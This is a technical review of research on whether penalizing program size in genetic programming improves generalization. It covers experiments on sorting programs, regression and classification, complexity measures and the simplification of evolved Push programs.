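A program can sort without a loop by carrying out a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Bubble sort written this way takes 45 steps for ten elements and 190 for twenty. The 45-step program passes every test on lists of ten but fails on many lists of eleven. A program with loops sorts lists of any length with the same few lines of code. In sorting, the general solution is short and one common way of failing to generalize requires long code. A size penalty therefore pushes the search in the right direction, but this may not be true of other tasks.

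One of the programs that O'Neill and colleagues evolved shows how short a general solution can be. For each position *i* in the list, it goes through every position *j* and swaps the two elements if the one at *j* is larger. This sorts the list correctly, although it looks wrong. The first pass brings the largest element to the front, and each later pass inserts one more element into its place among those already sorted. Stanley Fung published the same algorithm with a proof in 2021, in a paper titled "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"

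O'Neill and colleagues scored their programs on only five lists of 8 to 20 elements, and they don't list a size penalty among their settings. Their programs had to follow a grammar, a set of rules that fixes which statements can appear where. When the grammar included nested loops and a ready-made swap instruction, all 100 runs solved the problem. With the same loops but no swap instruction, no run found a solution, even after the researchers raised the population from 500 to 10,000. Including the swap instruction made far more difference here than a size penalty could have, since a penalty can't select a short solution that the search never reaches.

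### Difficulty and search

The effect of the language also complicates Kinnear's first result. Kinnear tried several sets of operations, and the less powerful ones made the problem harder. Suppose a powerful set yields 100 programs that pass the fitness cases, each with about 20 nodes, and 80 of them are general. A weaker set yields another 100 that pass, each with about 60 nodes, and 20 of them are general. Among all 200, short programs would be general four times as often as long ones, even if size made no difference within either set, because the weaker operations would lead to both longer programs and more failures to generalize.

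Comparing only runs with the same operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Programs tend to grow during a run, so one that succeeds late is likely to be longer. It may also have succeeded by accumulating patches for particular lists. Its length would then reflect how it evolved, and shortening it might not make it generalize better.

Kinnear's second result is stronger because it comes from an intervention. If the task and operations stay the same and only the size term changes, a harder task can't explain the difference. But the penalty acts throughout the run, and it may help the search as well as favour shorter programs among those that pass. The share of runs that end in a general program is the product of two shares:

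runs that yield a general program = runs that pass the fitness cases × passing programs that are general

Suppose 30 of 100 unpenalized runs produce a passing program, and 15 of those programs are general. If a penalty raises those numbers to 60 and 30, it doubles the number of general programs, but a passing program is no more likely to generalize than before. Kinnear did credit the size term with making evolution more effective. That is a good reason to penalize size when evolving a sort, but weaker evidence that shortness itself makes programs general.

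To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to report both shares, which takes many runs. If the penalty raised the share of passing programs that are general from 40% to 60%, an experiment would need about 95 passing programs with the penalty and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If only 30% of runs pass, that means more than 300 runs in each group.

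### Charging for every coefficient

Hitoshi Iba, Hugo de Garis and Taisuke Sato took the size penalty from information theory in *Genetic Programming Using a Minimum Description Length Principle* (1994). They did this partly to save computing time, most of which went to running large trees. They applied minimum description length first to decision trees and then to a system called STROGANOFF, which fits formulas to numerical data.

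Each internal node of a STROGANOFF tree takes two inputs and combines them in a quadratic formula:

*z* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₁*x*₂ + *a*₄*x*₁² + *a*₅*x*₂²

The inputs can be variables or the outputs of other nodes. Evolution chooses the shape of the tree, and least-squares regression sets the six coefficients at each node. The description length is

½ *N* log *S*² + ½ *k* log *N*

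where *N* is the number of fitness cases, *S*² is the mean squared error and *k* is the number of coefficients. The lowest total wins. The first term measures the cost of correcting the errors. The second charges ½ log *N* for each coefficient, because *N* cases determine a coefficient only to a precision of roughly 1/√*N*, and writing down any more digits would be a waste.

Without the second term, nothing in the training error would stop the search from growing the tree. A new node on top of an existing tree never makes the fit worse, because regression can always set *a*₁ to 1 and the other coefficients to 0, which passes the first input through unchanged. On noisy data, the new node nearly always makes the fit slightly better. The description-length rule adds a penalty of 3 log *N* for each new node, so a node improves the score only if it reduces the squared error by at least 24% with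 100 fitness cases, or at least 4% with 1,000.

The case for a penalty is stronger here than for sorting, because each extra node adds six numbers that the regression can use to fit noise. The size measure is also more relevant to overfitting than a node count, because *k* counts only the numbers fitted to the data.

Iba, de Garis and Sato reported that STROGANOFF generalized better than ordinary neural networks on pattern-recognition problems. This supports the system as a whole, but the gain could have come from differences in the formulas the two methods can express, in how they fit coefficients or in how they search. Measuring the penalty's contribution would require running STROGANOFF on the same problems without the second term, or with an ordinary limit on tree size in its place.

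### A penalty that waits for accuracy

Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein evolved tree-shaped neural networks in which some units computed weighted sums of their inputs and others computed products. In *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming* (1995), they derived a size penalty from Bayesian statistics and varied it during the run.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a network given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the network, multiplied by the network's prior probability. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and let *E* be the network's mean squared error on *N* cases. The probability of the data is then proportional to e^(−*NE*/2σ²). Suppose also that the prior probability falls with complexity *C* as e^(−γ*C*), where γ sets how strongly the user favours simple networks. The most probable network is the one that minimizes

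*NE*/2σ² + γ*C*

Multiplying by 2σ²/*N* gives the familiar linear penalty:

*E* + α*C*, where α = 2γσ²/*N*

The right complexity penalty α rises with the noise and falls with the amount of data. The preference for simple networks, however, comes entirely from the prior. A prior that favoured complex networks would give a negative α by the same algebra.

A fixed penalty per node can cause trouble early in a run, when every network is inaccurate. Suppose each node counts as 0.05 errors, and a network with 50 errors has a child with 48 errors and 60 more nodes. The extra nodes count as 3 errors, but the child makes only 2 fewer, so the parent scores better. The child may have been the first step towards an accurate network, but the population loses it and moves towards small networks that don't work.

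Zhang and Mühlenbein avoided this by calculating α afresh in each generation *g*. With errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their rule is

α(*g*) = *E*_best / (*N*² *Ĉ*) while *E*_best > ε

α(*g*) = 1 / (*N*² *E*_best *Ĉ*) once *E*_best ≤ ε

Here *E*_best is the error of the best program in the previous generation, and ε is the highest training error the user will accept. *Ĉ* is a forecast of the best program's size. It starts from the size of the previous best, *C*(*g*−1), and adds a running average Δ of the recent changes:

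*Ĉ*(*g*) = *C*(*g*−1) + Δ(*g*), where Δ(*g*) = ½[*C*(*g*−1) − *C*(*g*−2) + Δ(*g*−1)]

Dividing by *Ĉ* makes the penalty depend on how large a program is compared with the current best, so that it means the same for small and large networks. The following values are for 100 pass-or-fail cases, a forecast size of 40 and ε = 5%:

| Errors made by the previous best program | Extra nodes that cost as much as one error |
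|---|---|
| 30 | 13,333 |
| 10 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 |

While the best program makes more than five errors, size in practice only breaks ties. A more accurate child wins however many nodes it has added, within any realistic limit. When the best program gets down to five errors, the penalty per node jumps by a factor of hundreds, and it keeps rising as the remaining errors disappear. The search therefore improves accuracy first and shrinks programs afterwards. At exactly zero errors the formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a minimum value for *E*_best.

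The Bayesian argument supports at most part of this schedule. The noise in the data and the number of cases don't change during a run, so α shouldn't either. If the user doesn't know the noise level and estimates it from the best program's error, α should fall as the error falls. The first line of the rule does this, but the second raises α as the error falls. The change of direction makes sense as a way of managing the search, and any benefit from it comes from better search.

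The penalty is also mild, even late in a run. Suppose five of the 100 cases have wrong labels, so that the correct program makes five errors. One error then counts as much as 200 nodes, so a program that adds 15 nodes to reproduce a wrong label improves its score by overfitting. Choosing a lower ε makes this worse, because the penalty stays negligible until the program has fitted some of the wrong labels. With pass-or-fail cases, the rule therefore does little to stop a program from memorizing wrong labels. The problem is smaller when errors are decimal numbers, because the added nodes may reduce the total error only slightly.

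The adaptive rule and minimum description length both favour simpler programs, and both are derived from probability or coding theory, but they can select different programs from the same data. In the earlier example with 100 fitness cases, description length favoured program A, with 20 nodes and two errors, over program B, with 80 nodes and no errors. If the previous best program made two errors and the forecast size is 40, the adaptive rule favours B, because it penalizes B's 60 extra nodes less than a single error.

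Zhang and Mühlenbein tested the adaptive method on benchmark tasks and a medical diagnosis problem, and reported that it produced small networks while keeping enough variety in the population to reach the desired training accuracy. Their main claim about noise, from the earlier paper *Evolving Optimal Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Occam's Razor* (1993), is that a size term improved generalization on noisy data and made evolution converge faster. Kinnear found the same combination. A penalty has the best chance of preventing overfitting when the data are noisy, but the faster convergence means that the penalized runs also searched better. Comparing the final networks can't show how much of the gain came from reduced overfitting and how much from better search.

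### Size and generality in a game

Rosca (1996), in *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming*, studied this question in programs that play a version of Pac-Man, in which monsters chase an agent through a maze. Rosca treated program size as both affecting the search and resulting from it, and asked whether analyzing size and generality could help control the search. If influence runs in both directions, a correlation between the size of the final programs and their generality can't show which one affects the other.

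The game is partly random, so the same program can do well in one game and badly in the next, which makes generality harder to measure than in sorting. If a run picks the best of 500 programs from their scores in a few games, the winner is probably both good and lucky, and its average score will fall in new games whatever its size. To attribute this drop to size, an experimenter has to show that scores fall more for long programs than for short ones that scored the same during evolution.

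Rosca also studied programs with subroutines, whose size can be measured as written or with every call expanded. A 12-node subroutine called from five places takes up 17 nodes as written, counting one node for each call, and 60 nodes when expanded, though the program behaves the same either way. Only a penalty on written size rewards a program for reusing code. Reuse may help a program to generalize if the same situation keeps recurring in the game, so a benefit that seems to come from penalizing written size could be due to modularity instead.

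### Accurate models with no size limit

By contrast, Michael Cavaretta and Kumar Chellapilla's *Data Mining using Genetic Programming* (1999) questioned the version of Occam's razor that favours simpler models because they should predict better. Domingos attacked the same version that year. Cavaretta and Chellapilla used a variant of GP with no limit on complexity, which produced highly accurate models on a widely used dataset.

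Gagné and colleagues contrast this paper with several that had obtained interesting results from using parsimony pressure to improve generalization. In their summary, it found that a bias towards low complexity increased the error on new data in some circumstances. That is enough to refute the claim that a preference for small programs always helps. The theories behind the penalties also predict this result. If the true pattern is complicated and the data are plentiful, a strong penalty rejects parts of the program that the data support. Data-mining problems often have thousands of cases, so they are a likely place to find penalties that are too strong.

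The success of the unlimited models is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem. It doesn't show that a smaller model with the same training error would have done worse, and one dataset can't show how often this happens. The comparison between STROGANOFF and neural networks has much the same weakness. Iba, de Garis and Sato's penalized system did well against a different kind of method, while Cavaretta and Chellapilla's unpenalized system did well on a standard problem. Both results are possible whether a penalty helps, hurts or makes no difference, because neither shows how the same system would have done with the opposite setting.

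## Classification and regression: smaller models without better predictions

In 2006, Gagné and colleagues ran one GP system with and without a size penalty on six classification problems and tested both sets of programs on new data. Others have since made the same comparison for symbolic regression, in which GP evolves formulas that fit numerical data. The penalties nearly always made programs smaller, but their effect on predictions varied across datasets and was often too small to detect.

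### Six classification problems

Each of the six datasets called for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a tumour was benign or an e-mail was spam. The evolved programs were formulas that took in the features of a case. A negative result put the case in one class, and zero or more put it in the other. Gagné and colleagues compared four versions of the system:

- The baseline chose parents by their errors on the training data and returned the program with the fewest.
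- The tie-break version did the same, except that a tournament between programs with equal errors went to the smaller one.
- The validation version evolved programs on two-thirds of the training data. In every generation it took the programs with the best trade-offs between errors and size, tried them on the remaining third, and finally returned the one that did best there.
- The fourth version combined tie-breaking with validation.

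Each version ran 100 times per dataset, ten times for each of ten ways of holding out a tenth of the data. These are the average error rates on the held-out cases:

| Task | Cases | Baseline | Validation | Tie-break | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | 31.2% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 32.1% |
| Credit approval | 1,000 | 29.3% | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
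| Radar signals | 351 | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Spam | 4,601 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

Tie-breaking lowered the error on three datasets and raised it on the other three. Averaged over all six, the error was 18.9% with or without it. Results varied enough between runs that tie-breaking could still lower the average error by up to about half a percentage point, but a much larger benefit is unlikely.

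The trees shrank on both data sets. On the breast cancer data, the average final tree had 83 nodes in the baseline, 22 with tie-breaking and 6.5 with both methods. On the credit data, the figures were 175, 142 and 55. Trees averaging about six or seven nodes diagnosed tumours as well as trees averaging 83, so the extra code in the larger trees neither improved nor worsened predictions on new cases.

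There was overfitting for a penalty to reduce. On the credit data, the baseline programs misclassified 22.7% of the training cases and 29.3% of the held-out ones. With tie-breaking, the trees were 19% smaller, but the error rates were 22.6% and 29.1%, so the gap was practically the same.

A stronger penalty might have done more, because when size only breaks ties, a program that adds 20 nodes to reproduce one wrong label still wins its tournament. Node counts also understated how much these programs could memorize, because a program could include a copy of a randomly chosen training case. That copy counted as one node even on the spam data, where it held 57 numbers.

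Gagné and colleagues emphasized consistency more. When they used both methods together, the middle half of the test results covered a narrower range on four of the six datasets. Tie-breaking alone probably didn't cause this, since it left the standard deviation unchanged on the breast cancer data (2.3 percentage points) and the credit data (3.8 percentage points). The combined version also needed 45% to 85% less computing than the baseline, which is a good practical reason to use it.

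It is more surprising that validation didn't reduce the error, because the counting argument supports testing a few finished programs on fresh data. But this version tested many programs on the validation cases in every generation, and it evolved them on a third less data. On the radar data, the chosen programs had an error of 7.5% on the validation cases and 11.3% on the held-out ones. Gagné and colleagues suspected that some had fitted the validation cases by chance.

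### Simple operations and generous size limits

Users can restrict the complexity of the operations in a program as well as its size. Fitzgerald and Ryan (2014), in *On size, complexity and generalisation error in GP*, varied both restrictions on five yes-or-no classification problems. The simplest set of operations consistently had the best average performance, in many cases by a statistically significant margin. The best results came from combining these operations with a looser size limit than someone aiming for parsimony would choose.

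This result is consistent with the counting theorem. Each node takes two bits if programs are built from four symbols, and four bits if they are built from 16. An 80-node tree in the smaller language therefore has the same code length as a 40-node tree in the larger one, and the same guarantee. A user can limit the number of possible programs by shortening the list of operations while still allowing large trees. However, fewer operations can also make the search easier, so better average performance doesn't necessarily mean less overfitting.

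### Drug models without bloat

A size penalty has more overfitting to prevent in symbolic regression, because the target is a decimal number and a larger formula can nearly always fit noisy measurements slightly better. Data are also scarce in many applications of symbolic regression. Drug developers, for example, want to use a molecule's structure to predict its oral bioavailability, the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream.

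Sara Silva and Leonardo Vanneschi worked on this problem with operator equalisation, a method that controls how many programs of each size a population contains. *Time Control or Size Control*, by Sambo, Azad and colleagues, describes how it works. The computer sorts the population into bins by size, such as one to five nodes and six to ten nodes. It sets each bin's quota for the next generation based on the average fitness of the programs in that bin. For example, if there are 500 programs in three bins whose average fitness is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with higher values better, quotas in proportion to fitness are 100, 150 and 250. It then breeds children as usual but fills the bins according to the quotas. Programs can therefore grow only while growth is improving fitness.

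Operator equalisation is designed to control bloat. Silva and Vanneschi (2009), in *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting*, tried two versions on the bioavailability data. Both were free of bloat and produced smaller formulas than standard GP without compromising generalization, but the paper does not claim that they solved overfitting. *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming* had started from the stronger hypothesis that bloat might cause overfitting and keep the search from finding simpler, more general formulas. *Bloat Free Genetic Programming*, a later study of bioavailability with the newest form of the method, still reported unexpected behaviour related to overfitting.

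This may be because the quotas depend on fitness, and fitting the noise in the fitness cases improves a formula's fitness. Operator equalisation then gives such formulas larger quotas, as it would if they had captured a real pattern.

Short formulas can also easily overfit drug data. *Variance based Selection to Improve Test Set Performance in Genetic Programming* (Azad and Ryan, 2011) uses a toxicity dataset with 626 variables and only 234 molecules, of which 164 were for training. If none of the variables had anything to do with toxicity or with each other, the best of them would typically still have a correlation of about 0.25 with toxicity on the training molecules. A formula consisting of only that variable would be as small as possible but useless for predicting the toxicity of new molecules. Penalizing node count doesn't address this, because a variable adds one node whether it was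 picked from 626 or from two. Description length does reflect the difference, since it takes 9.3 bits to specify one of 626 variables and one bit to specify one of two.

### Measuring what a formula does

A formula's length can also be a poor guide to its shape. sin(50·x) has four nodes and crosses zero more than 150 times as x goes from 0 to 10. Sambo and colleagues give the opposite example of 4x + 8x + 2x + x + x, which has 15 nodes and is the straight line 16x. A size penalty favours the first formula, although its predictions between two data points can be almost anything from −1 to 1. The same problem arises with ordinary arithmetic, since 1/(x − 0.5) has only five nodes but grows towards infinity in magnitude near 0.5. For this reason, the constant-fitting term in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* depends on how sharply predictions can change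 as well as on size.

Researchers therefore tried to measure functional complexity, which is how irregular a program's outputs are. In *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming*, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva proposed a separate measure for each of the three properties in the title, so that experimenters could see whether they were correlated.

Their measure of bloat compares growth with progress since the start of the run:

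bloat = relative increase in average size / relative decrease in average error

If the average program grows from 20 nodes to 60 while the average error halves, bloat is 2/0.5 = 4. If the error falls by only 10%, bloat is 20.

The overfitting measure is how much the gap between the best program's error on the training data and its error on unseen data has widened since the generation with the lowest unseen error so far. Suppose the training error was 8 and the unseen error 10 in that generation, and they are now 5 and 12. The gap has widened from 2 to 7, so overfitting is 5. The measure is zero whenever the unseen error reaches a new low or is below the training error.

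To measure a formula's functional complexity, the computer sorts its outputs by input value, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the sizes of the changes in slope. With inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula 16x gives 0, 16, 32 and 48. The slope never changes, so its complexity is zero, however many nodes it has. A formula that gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 has slopes of 1, −1 and 1, so its complexity is 4. With several input variables, the computer repeats this for each one and takes the average. This is crude, because two cases that are neighbours on one variable may be far apart on all the others. The result also depends on the scale of the outputs, so multiplying the second formula by ten raises its complexity to 40.

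In *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting*, Trujillo, Silva and colleagues (2011) compared this slope measure with one based on Hölder regularity, which describes how jagged a function is around each point. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, though the regularity measure might be useful in extreme cases.

Silva and Vanneschi also co-authored a paper with a more hopeful result at the same conference. *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming* (Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues, 2011) defined a graph-based measure of complexity and found, on three real regression problems, that it correlated better with performance on new data than an earlier measure had. A second measure, of how well GP learned the difficult training points, was negatively correlated with performance on new data, which makes sense if some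 points are difficult because they are noisy.

No measure of this kind can work on every dataset if it is computed from the formula alone. A formula overfits when it is more irregular than the process that produced the data, and the experimenter doesn't know how irregular that process is. A flat line has no functional complexity but may be a terrible model, while a formula for a vibrating string has to oscillate.

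### Penalizing variance instead of size

Azad and Ryan compared a size penalty with a penalty on the variance of a formula's outputs over the training data. Calculating this variance takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the right answers. Any formula whose outputs varied more than the target values received the worst possible fitness. In tournaments, a formula won if it was at least as good as its rival on both error and variance and better on one. Otherwise, a formula won if it gained much more on one measure than it lost on the other. If none did, the formula with the lower variance won.

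The controls were standard GP and a version that used the same tournament rule with node count in place of variance. All three systems broke ties by size. The four problems were to predict bioavailability, toxicity, the strength of concrete and a chemical composition at a Dow plant. With 500 runs for each combination, even small differences between the averages were detectable.

The variance rule predicted new data better than standard GP on three of the four problems, with formulas about as long as standard GP's. The node-count rule produced much shorter formulas on every problem except toxicity, but it predicted new data better than standard GP on only one problem.

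On the concrete data, the variance rule did worse than standard GP on both the training and the held-out cases. Azad and Ryan suggest that reducing variance may have interfered with reducing error. They also acknowledge that variance is an imperfect measure of smoothness. Between 0 and 1, the straight line 10x has a variance of 8.3, far higher than the variance of about 0.5 for the rapidly oscillating sin(50·x). The benefit on the other three problems may therefore have come from suppressing extreme predictions rather than from a preference for smooth curves.

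They are also cautious about size, noting that their formulas used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and that size and simplicity may be related in other settings. They mention an experiment by Castelli and colleagues in which using node count as one of two separate goals worked as well on new data as using the variance of the errors, while fighting bloat with a single goal brought no improvement.

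Sambo and colleagues controlled evaluation time instead of size. Evaluation time rises with both the number of nodes and the time each operation takes. A sine takes longer to compute than a sum, so a 75-node formula full of sines and cosines took as long to run as a 175-node formula of sums and differences. They adapted four size-control methods, including double tournament, the Tarpeian method and operator equalisation, to control time. Across five problems, controlling time produced more accurate formulas in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and controlling size did so in two. The formulas evolved under time control were also more accurate on the training data, which suggests a better search, so the experiment can't establish that controlling time reduced overfitting.

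### Penalizing size only when overfitting starts

The case for a size penalty might be stronger if the user applied it only when needed. Kronberger (2010), in *Symbolic Regression for Knowledge Discovery*, built such a system around covariant parsimony pressure, which recalculates the penalty in every generation to steer average program size. Each generation, the system ranked all programs by their scores on the training data and again by their scores on validation data. While the two rankings agreed, it let average size grow by 5% per generation. When the correlation between them fell too low, which Kronberger treated as a sign of overfitting, the system shrank the average by 5% per generation until the rankings agreed again.

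Kronberger tested the system on data from a chemical process and on house prices in Boston, with 30 runs for each version. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect:

| Version | Chemical: nodes | Training R² | Test R² | Housing: nodes | Training R² | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No size control | 1,543 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 2,207 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
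| Limit of 250 nodes | 205 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 227 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Pressure when overfitting | 97 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 83 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The fixed limit removed almost nine-tenths of the code and made practically no difference to the test results. The adaptive system did slightly better than standard GP on both datasets, but the margins of error overlap.

*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* concludes that the adaptive method alleviates overfitting on the two datasets. Kronberger's charts of test scores during the runs support this only in part. On the chemical data, standard GP showed no overfitting, although the adaptive method did lead to better test scores. On the housing data, standard GP overfitted and the adaptive method did so less. But the final programs for the housing data had a larger gap between training and test scores with the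 adaptive method. Their training R² was 0.76, compared with 0.45 for standard GP, while their test R² was only 0.35, compared with 0.30, so the gap more than doubled. The small improvement in test R² came from formulas that fitted both training and test data better. Standard GP had produced formulas of more than 2,000 nodes that fitted even the training data badly.

Results differed most between the two datasets when the pressure was constant, with no overfitting signal. This penalty was too strong for the chemical data, where it cut formulas to 31 nodes and lowered the test R² from 0.43 to 0.36. It was very useful on the housing data, where Kronberger combined it with offspring selection, a stricter rule about which children survive. Formulas shrank from 2,604 nodes to 34, and the test R² rose from 0.30 to 0.42, the best result on that dataset. The training R² also rose, from 0.56 to 0.77.

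### Choosing a short formula after the search

Most of these experiments change the search and the preference for short programs at the same time. Kronberger, de França and colleagues separated the two in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* (2026). Each search minimized both error and length, and produced a list of formulas ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. They then applied several selection rules to the same lists, so differences between the chosen formulas could only come from the rules.

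One rule was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula that adds a charge for each fitted constant to a measure of error. BIC doesn't charge for structure, so adding a sine or another variable is free if it brings no new constant. A search that tries hundreds of thousands of structures will find some that reduce the error by luck. Kronberger and colleagues therefore also tried BIC with an extra charge for the length of the formula:

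*k* ln *n* + the sum of ln *c*

Here *k* is the number of operations and variables in the formula, *n* is the number of different ones, and each *c* is a whole-number constant. The formula m·v·v/2 for kinetic energy has six such symbols, four of them different, and one constant, so its length is 6 ln 4 + ln 2, or about 9 units (13 bits). With four different symbols, the length added by ten extra nodes is offset if they reduce the mean squared error by about 24% with 100 fitness cases, or 2.7% with 1,000.

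On a standard artificial problem with noisy training data, these were the median results on noise-free test data. R² now measures how much better a formula does than always predicting the average, and a negative value means that it does worse:

| Training cases | Test R², BIC | Test R², BIC with length charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.63 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
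| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Penalizing length made results much better with 50 cases but gave no useful benefit with 1,000. The penalty also helped more when the data were noisier. On a related problem with 100 training cases, it raised the median R² from 0.990 to 0.998 with little noise and from −1.63 to 0.49 with a lot. One would expect this pattern from the counting theorem, since lucky fits are most common when data are scarce and noisy.

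Description length penalizes both a formula's structure and the precision of its constants. Over all 34 problems, it had an estimated 73% chance of picking a better formula than plain BIC, and it was practically equivalent to BIC with the length penalty. The exceptions included an industrial dataset with 3,136 training cases, where the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes complexity the least of all the rules, had the best median result.

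This is good evidence that preferring short formulas among those a search has already found can improve predictions. It doesn't show that shortening a formula helps, because the rules only select formulas and don't change them.

Two further experiments tested whether stronger pressure toward simplicity would help more. The first replaced plain length with description length during the search. The chosen formulas had an estimated 89% chance of a shorter description than those from the plain-length search, but only a 50.2% chance of predicting better, which is about even. The second combined error and complexity into a single score and used it to select parents. Every scoring rule tried did worse than the two-goal search. Rules that penalized length eliminated the population's variety early, and the runs settled on short formulas that underfitted, missing real patterns in the data. Kronberger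 and colleagues advise against using the rules this way.

Shortness isn't always a reliable criterion even for choosing among finished formulas. *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming* (Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five criteria ranked evolved formulas by their error on new data. No criterion was reliable across all 20 real datasets. Those that focused on accuracy often led to overfitting, and those that favoured simplicity could underfit. *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models* (2025) replaces size with a complexity measure that takes the data into account, and reports that this measure can identify formulas more likely to generalize.

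In a larger comparison, *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested size against several measures of behaviour on 58 real datasets. They generally used only 100 training cases per dataset, so a penalty had a good chance to help. They point out that x₁·x₂ and sin(sin(x)) are the same size, although the second is a more complicated function. Their alternative to size is a measure of how far a formula bends between neighbouring cases. The penalty is the squared difference between the formula's prediction at a point between two inputs and the value at that point on a straight line joining its predictions for those inputs. For x², the prediction halfway between 1 and 3 is 4, while the straight line gives 5. Any formula for a straight line has zero penalty, however long it is.

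Zhang and colleagues report that minimizing this bending was effective compared with seven other approaches to complexity, including a penalty on node count. All of them ran in the same GP framework, but they didn't all choose the final formula in the same way. The bending method weighted its penalty ten times more heavily on datasets that seemed noisy, while the size penalty had no such adjustment. Some of the bending method's advantage could have come from this adjustment rather than from penalizing bending instead of size.

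## Removing code from programs that already pass every test

A more direct test is to shorten finished programs and see whether they generalize better. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues did this with 899 evolved programs that passed every fitness case. They deleted code that wasn't needed to pass those cases, and the share of programs that got every held-out input right rose from 65% to 76%. This is the best evidence that shortening a program can make it generalize, but the study doesn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of changing code that no fitness case depends on.

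### A language that tolerates deletion

The programs were written in Push, a language that Lee Spector and others developed for GP. A Push program is a list of instructions, constants and parenthesized blocks. It keeps each type of data, such as whole numbers or text, on a separate stack. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stacks and puts its result back. For example, the program `3 4 +` puts 3 and then 4 on the whole-number stack, and the `+` replaces them with 7. If the stack holds only one number, the `+` does nothing.

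Any list of instructions with balanced parentheses is therefore a program that runs, and it still runs after some instructions are deleted. But deleting a plus sign from a tree-based program leaves two subtrees with nothing to join them.

Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, used this property to shorten finished programs. Their procedure has four steps:

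1. Run the program on all the fitness cases and record its error on each one.
2. Pick a random change. Four times out of five, delete one or two items, each of which can be an instruction, a constant or a whole block. Otherwise, remove the parentheses inside a randomly chosen item.
3. Run the new program on the same cases. Keep it if every error is the same as before, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
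4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 10,000 times.

This takes as many program evaluations as ten generations of 1,000 programs, which is a small addition to a run of 300 generations.

Spector and Helmuth applied the procedure 100 times to each of several evolved programs for four problems, including counting words and multiplying three-bit numbers. It reliably made the programs smaller, though the final size varied between attempts because the deletions are random. They measured only size, since they wanted to make programs easier to read and maintain. Researchers discovered the possible benefit for generalization by accident, when they used the procedure in other experiments and noticed that some programs failed on held-out inputs before simplification but succeeded afterwards.

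### How a deletion can repair a program

Algebraic simplification, such as replacing y − y with 0, can't make a program generalize better because it never changes the program's output. In *Simplification of genetic programs*, Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022) call this kind of simplification "exact" and use "approximate" for methods that can change what a program does. The Push procedure is approximate because it checks results only on the fitness cases.

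Suppose the task is to return a number without its minus sign, and the fitness cases are numbers between −100 and 100. An evolved program does this correctly, except for a rule that returns 0 for any number above 500. Deleting the rule doesn't change the results on the fitness cases, so the procedure keeps the deletion, and the program now works for every number. But if the fitness cases include no negative numbers, the procedure can also delete the code that removes the minus sign, because the results on those cases stay the same. The program then gives the wrong answer for every negative number.

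Which of these happens more often depends on the fitness cases. If they are numerous and varied, deleting code that a correct program needs will usually cause an error on at least one of them, and the procedure will restore the code. Code that affects none of the cases can't have contributed to the program's score, so it gives right answers on other inputs only by luck. Once it is removed, those inputs are handled by code that has at least worked on the fitness cases.

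This kind of code can be hard to notice in Push because an instruction that needs two numbers does nothing when the stack holds only one. The instruction may do nothing on every fitness case, then make the answer wrong on a new input that leaves a second number on the stack.

Javed and colleagues argue instead that pruning helps by limiting overfitting, because it removes excess code that programs grew to fit corner cases in the training data. This can be only part of the explanation for the Push results, because the procedure restores any code whose removal causes an error on a fitness case. It can therefore remove a patch for a corner case in the training data only if other code already handles that case.

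### The experiment on 24 programming exercises

Helmuth and colleagues took their programs from an earlier experiment. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collected 29 exercises for beginning programmers, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting the vowels in a string. Helmuth and Spector ran PushGP, a GP system for Push, on each exercise with several ways of choosing parents. The most successful was lexicase selection, which chooses a parent by going through the fitness cases in random order and, at each case, keeping only the remaining programs that have the best result on it. Most exercises had 100 to 200 fitness cases and 1,000 or 2,000 held-out cases.

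A program counted as general only if it got every held-out case right, so one error in 1,000 cases was a failure.

Helmuth and colleagues took every program that passed all the fitness cases in the 100 lexicase runs on each exercise. They included the 22 exercises on which at least one program generalized, and added two more. On one of these, 14 programs had passed the fitness cases but none had generalized. PushGP solved the other only after they supplied more fitness cases. Each of the 24 exercises had between one and 100 programs.

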